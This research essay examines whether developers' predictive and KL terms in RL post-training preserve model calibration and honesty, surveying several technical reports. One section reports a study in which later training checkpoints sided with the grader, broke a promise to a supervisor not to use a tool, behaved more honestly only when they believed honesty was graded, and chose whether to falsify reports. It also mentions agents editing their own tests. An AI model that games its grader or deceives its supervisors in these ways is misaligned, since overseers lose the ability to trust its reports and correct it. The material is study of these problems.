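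The 48% error rate is close to the 50% rate of wrong answers in the training conversations, so the model may have learned to give false answers about half the time while still representing the true ones. A probe could help distinguish this from lost knowledge, but GPT-4.1's activations are not public.

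## What the developers of large models do and report

Developers of large models seldom publish comparisons of training runs with and without a predictive term, because each run is expensive. But several explain in technical reports how much of the predictive objective they keep and why.

### Kimi K2's log loss on selected samples

The recent method most similar to InstructGPT's pretraining mix is in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on an open model with a trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the developers added a log loss on a dataset of hand-selected, high-quality samples to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of rewarded tasks. They write that this substantially improved generalization, but their description gives no figures for the improvement, the weight of the loss or the size of the dataset.

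The term is closer to continued supervised fine-tuning than to continued pretraining, although they call it a PTX loss, because it uses selected samples rather than web text. In the worked case, log loss on text that records every outcome is lowest at a P(A) of 0.60. But if the people selecting samples keep only the answer that is usually right, every sample has the answer A, and log loss is lowest at a P(A) of 1, where the reward is also highest. Selected samples are less likely than web text to teach common falsehoods, but there is also less reason to expect them to preserve calibration.

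The developers also discourage the model from moving far from its own previous version. For each prompt x, the previous policy π_old writes several responses, and training minimizes the average of

$$
\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2
$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the responses and τ sets the strength of the restraint. The square is zero when a response's log probability has changed by its reward advantage divided by τ. This gives nearly the same optimum as a KL penalty, with the previous policy as the reference.

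The difference is that the previous policy changes each round. If each round reached its optimum, ten rounds at τ = 1 would move the model about as far as training once with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, as with periodic resets of the reference model. The restraint limits how fast the model moves but not its final distance from the original predictor.

In Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training still compares the policy with the previous one, by penalizing the squared log-ratio of each token. It also ignores the reward gradient from tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval. The report's description of reinforcement learning doesn't mention a PTX loss, so it is unclear whether the developers dropped it.

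### Weaker KL penalties

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the loss included a KL penalty towards a reference model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the same company's developers varied the penalty's strength by domain and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. In the CARE-RFT experiments, the penalty also hurt performance in mathematics, but removing it made answers on other subjects worse.

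The DeepSeek developers also corrected the penalty's gradient. The common estimator, which Song and colleagues used too, pushes the model in the direction of a forward KL. Multiplying it by the ratio of the current model's probability to the probability under the policy that generated the sample gives the gradient of the intended reverse KL. They did this to make training more stable, but it also weakens the pull back towards alternatives that the model has dropped. If the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and one has fallen to 0.001 in the model, the uncorrected penalty pulls that token's logit back about 70 times as hard, on average, as the corrected one. This pull comes from rare and very large updates, because the token appears in only one sample in a thousand.

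Developers increasingly omit the KL penalty when training agents. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the example of GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". *GLM-5* (2026) describes training that lets the model learn continuously from long interactions. Another example is TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

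Lambert explains that long tasks have made a different kind of drift more urgent, between the model in training and the one that produced the data. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and training may change the model in the meantime. The software that generates the sessions can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. In TMax, instability grew once sessions passed ten turns and was absent below five. Developers therefore try to limit this gap, as Moonshot does, rather than the distance from the starting model.

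Lambert also argues that the KL penalty matters less with verifiable rewards, because these rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but less convincing for an agent that can edit its own tests, as the models in Countdown-Code did.

The KL penalty is still common in RLHF, and the open-instruct training code uses a fixed β of 0.05. Developers have largely stopped using a controller that raised or lowered β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues considered their heavy-tailed failure more likely under such a target, so this change may have removed one risk.

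### Log loss in preference training

Some developers add a log loss to preference training instead. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one, even if both become less likely. If the preferred response's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one's falls from 1% to 0.1%, the DPO loss improves. An added log loss on the preferred response keeps its probability high in absolute terms.

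Meta's developers also added a predictive term, with a weight of 0.2, when training Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They wanted to preserve the format of the model's answers and to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. Because the term trains the model to predict selected answers, it increases the model's confidence in what raters preferred, whether or not that confidence is justified.

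| Model | Date | Predictive term or anchor | Stated reason | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Log loss on preferred responses, with DPO | Keep format and probability of preferred responses | More stable training |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Log loss on selected samples; restraint towards previous policy | Prevent forgetting and overfitting; stable learning | Better generalization, without figures |
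| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | KL penalty that varies by domain | Domains benefit from different strengths | Weak or no penalty can help in mathematics |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Restraint towards previous policy | Limit drift from the policy that generated the data | More stable training, credited to ignoring some tokens |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | No KL penalty | Faster improvement | No separate figure |
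| TMax | 2026 | No KL penalty | Higher reward | A small penalty reduced collapse but lowered reward |

None of these reasons or effects concerns honesty or calibration. Developers chose the terms to keep training stable and benchmark scores high.

### Merging specialist models

Several developers now train separate specialists and merge them into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the probability a specialist teacher gives in the same context. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher supervises a response, and the loss is a reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.

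Moonshot seems to have used a similar method. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. According to research notes by Diogenes, also titled *Kimi K3*, this produced nine specialist models, which the developers distilled into one.

Distillation, like a KL penalty, gives the model a full set of probabilities to match. With a KL penalty, these come from an earlier copy of the model, while in distillation they come from a specialist teacher that has usually had reward training. If that training has raised the teacher's P(A) from 0.60 to 0.99, a student that matches the teacher perfectly is just as overconfident.

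*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a distillation method that partly limits how much the student model changes. Four specialists supply 90% of the distillation and a "self-anchor" supplies the other 10%, presumably by holding the student to its own earlier behaviour. In the second stage, the target is a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities, with a weight of 0.2, and those of a frozen copy of the student, with a weight of 0.8. If the teacher gives a token 90% and the frozen copy gives it 10%, the target is 26%. The developers found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell.

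### Calibration and accuracy in released models

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) still contains the best-known measurement of calibration in a large commercial model. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprinted, show that expected calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI did not publish the post-training recipe. If it included a KL penalty and a pretraining mix, as InstructGPT's did, they did not prevent the loss of calibration, but if it included neither, the plots are no evidence about what such terms can do.

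A year earlier, Anthropic had found that large models could keep their abilities without a pretraining mix. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues reported that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when prompts had no worked examples, and about the same when they did. The researchers used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. The benchmark results suggest that the alignment tax on knowledge shrinks with scale, but they don't suggest the same for calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that other Anthropic models from that period looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF.

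Newer reports more often give rates of factual error. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 model answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, shows the opposite pattern. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the largest model avoided hallucination much better than the three closed models it was compared with, but all three answered more questions correctly. The developers credit strong factual grounding, but the model could also get these results by declining to answer more often. That would be honest if it declined mainly when it didn't know the answer.

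Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model admits what it doesn't know. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised set of SimpleQA's factual questions, *Kimi K2.5* reports scores from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 at 36.9%. A model that scores 36.9% could admit ignorance on all the other questions or answer every one of them wrongly.

The same report makes one claim about calibration. The developers suggest that reinforcement learning on images improved it by "reducing uncertainty" on questions that resemble visual tasks. After this training, Kimi K2.5's score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on graduate-level science questions. These scores are good evidence that the training did not erase knowledge. But lower uncertainty improves calibration only if the model was underconfident before, and the scores don't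 show whether it was.

### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

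Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents say that the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the quotation marks that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the model can't simply imitate an example. In tests on models trained to please a known party, the method usually identified that party.

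The researchers applied it to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the conflict was between two of those other parties, which makes it less likely that the trend arose just because later checkpoints learned the documents better. The trend was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

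A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. But when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. The late checkpoint could therefore look more honest than the early one on an honesty test that the model recognizes as graded.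 The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers instilled the beliefs with a predictive objective, ordinary log loss on text, and the late checkpoint then used them to decide whether to lie. Better prediction of text about graders may thus give a reward-seeking model more accurate information about what to aim for. The researchers left ordinary pretraining text out of the fine-tuning because earlier work had used such text to make implanted facts less prominent.

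Some developers look for the same tendency inside their models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that such unspoken reasoning grew during Claude Fable 5's training, and that suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward.

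Training that directly rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to favour what the grader prefers. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the version trained this way shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. Højmark and colleagues compared models with different amounts and kinds of reward training, but did not vary a KL penalty or a pretraining mix.

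### Why the predictive term's effect remains unknown

Comparing a base model with its released version measures the combined effect of everything the developers did in between, including supervised fine-tuning, several kinds of reward and a new prompt format. Successive models also differ in several ways. Between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, changed the reinforcement learning objective and used reward models more widely. If K2.5 turned out to be worse calibrated, the apparent absence of a PTX loss would be only one of many possible causes.

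Developers also reward some kinds of honesty directly. Kimi K2's developers trained it using a judge model to find factual claims that the context didn't support, and a separate check to catch responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Either could make the model more honest with or without the PTX loss.

Closed developers seldom disclose their values of β and γ, or even whether they use these terms. TMax's developers are an exception because they compared training with and without a small KL penalty, but they report a trade-off between collapse and reward, not one involving honesty or calibration. Moonshot has released both the base and post-trained versions of Kimi K2, so anyone with enough computing power could measure how calibration changed between them. Measuring the PTX loss's contribution would require repeating the reinforcement learning without it.
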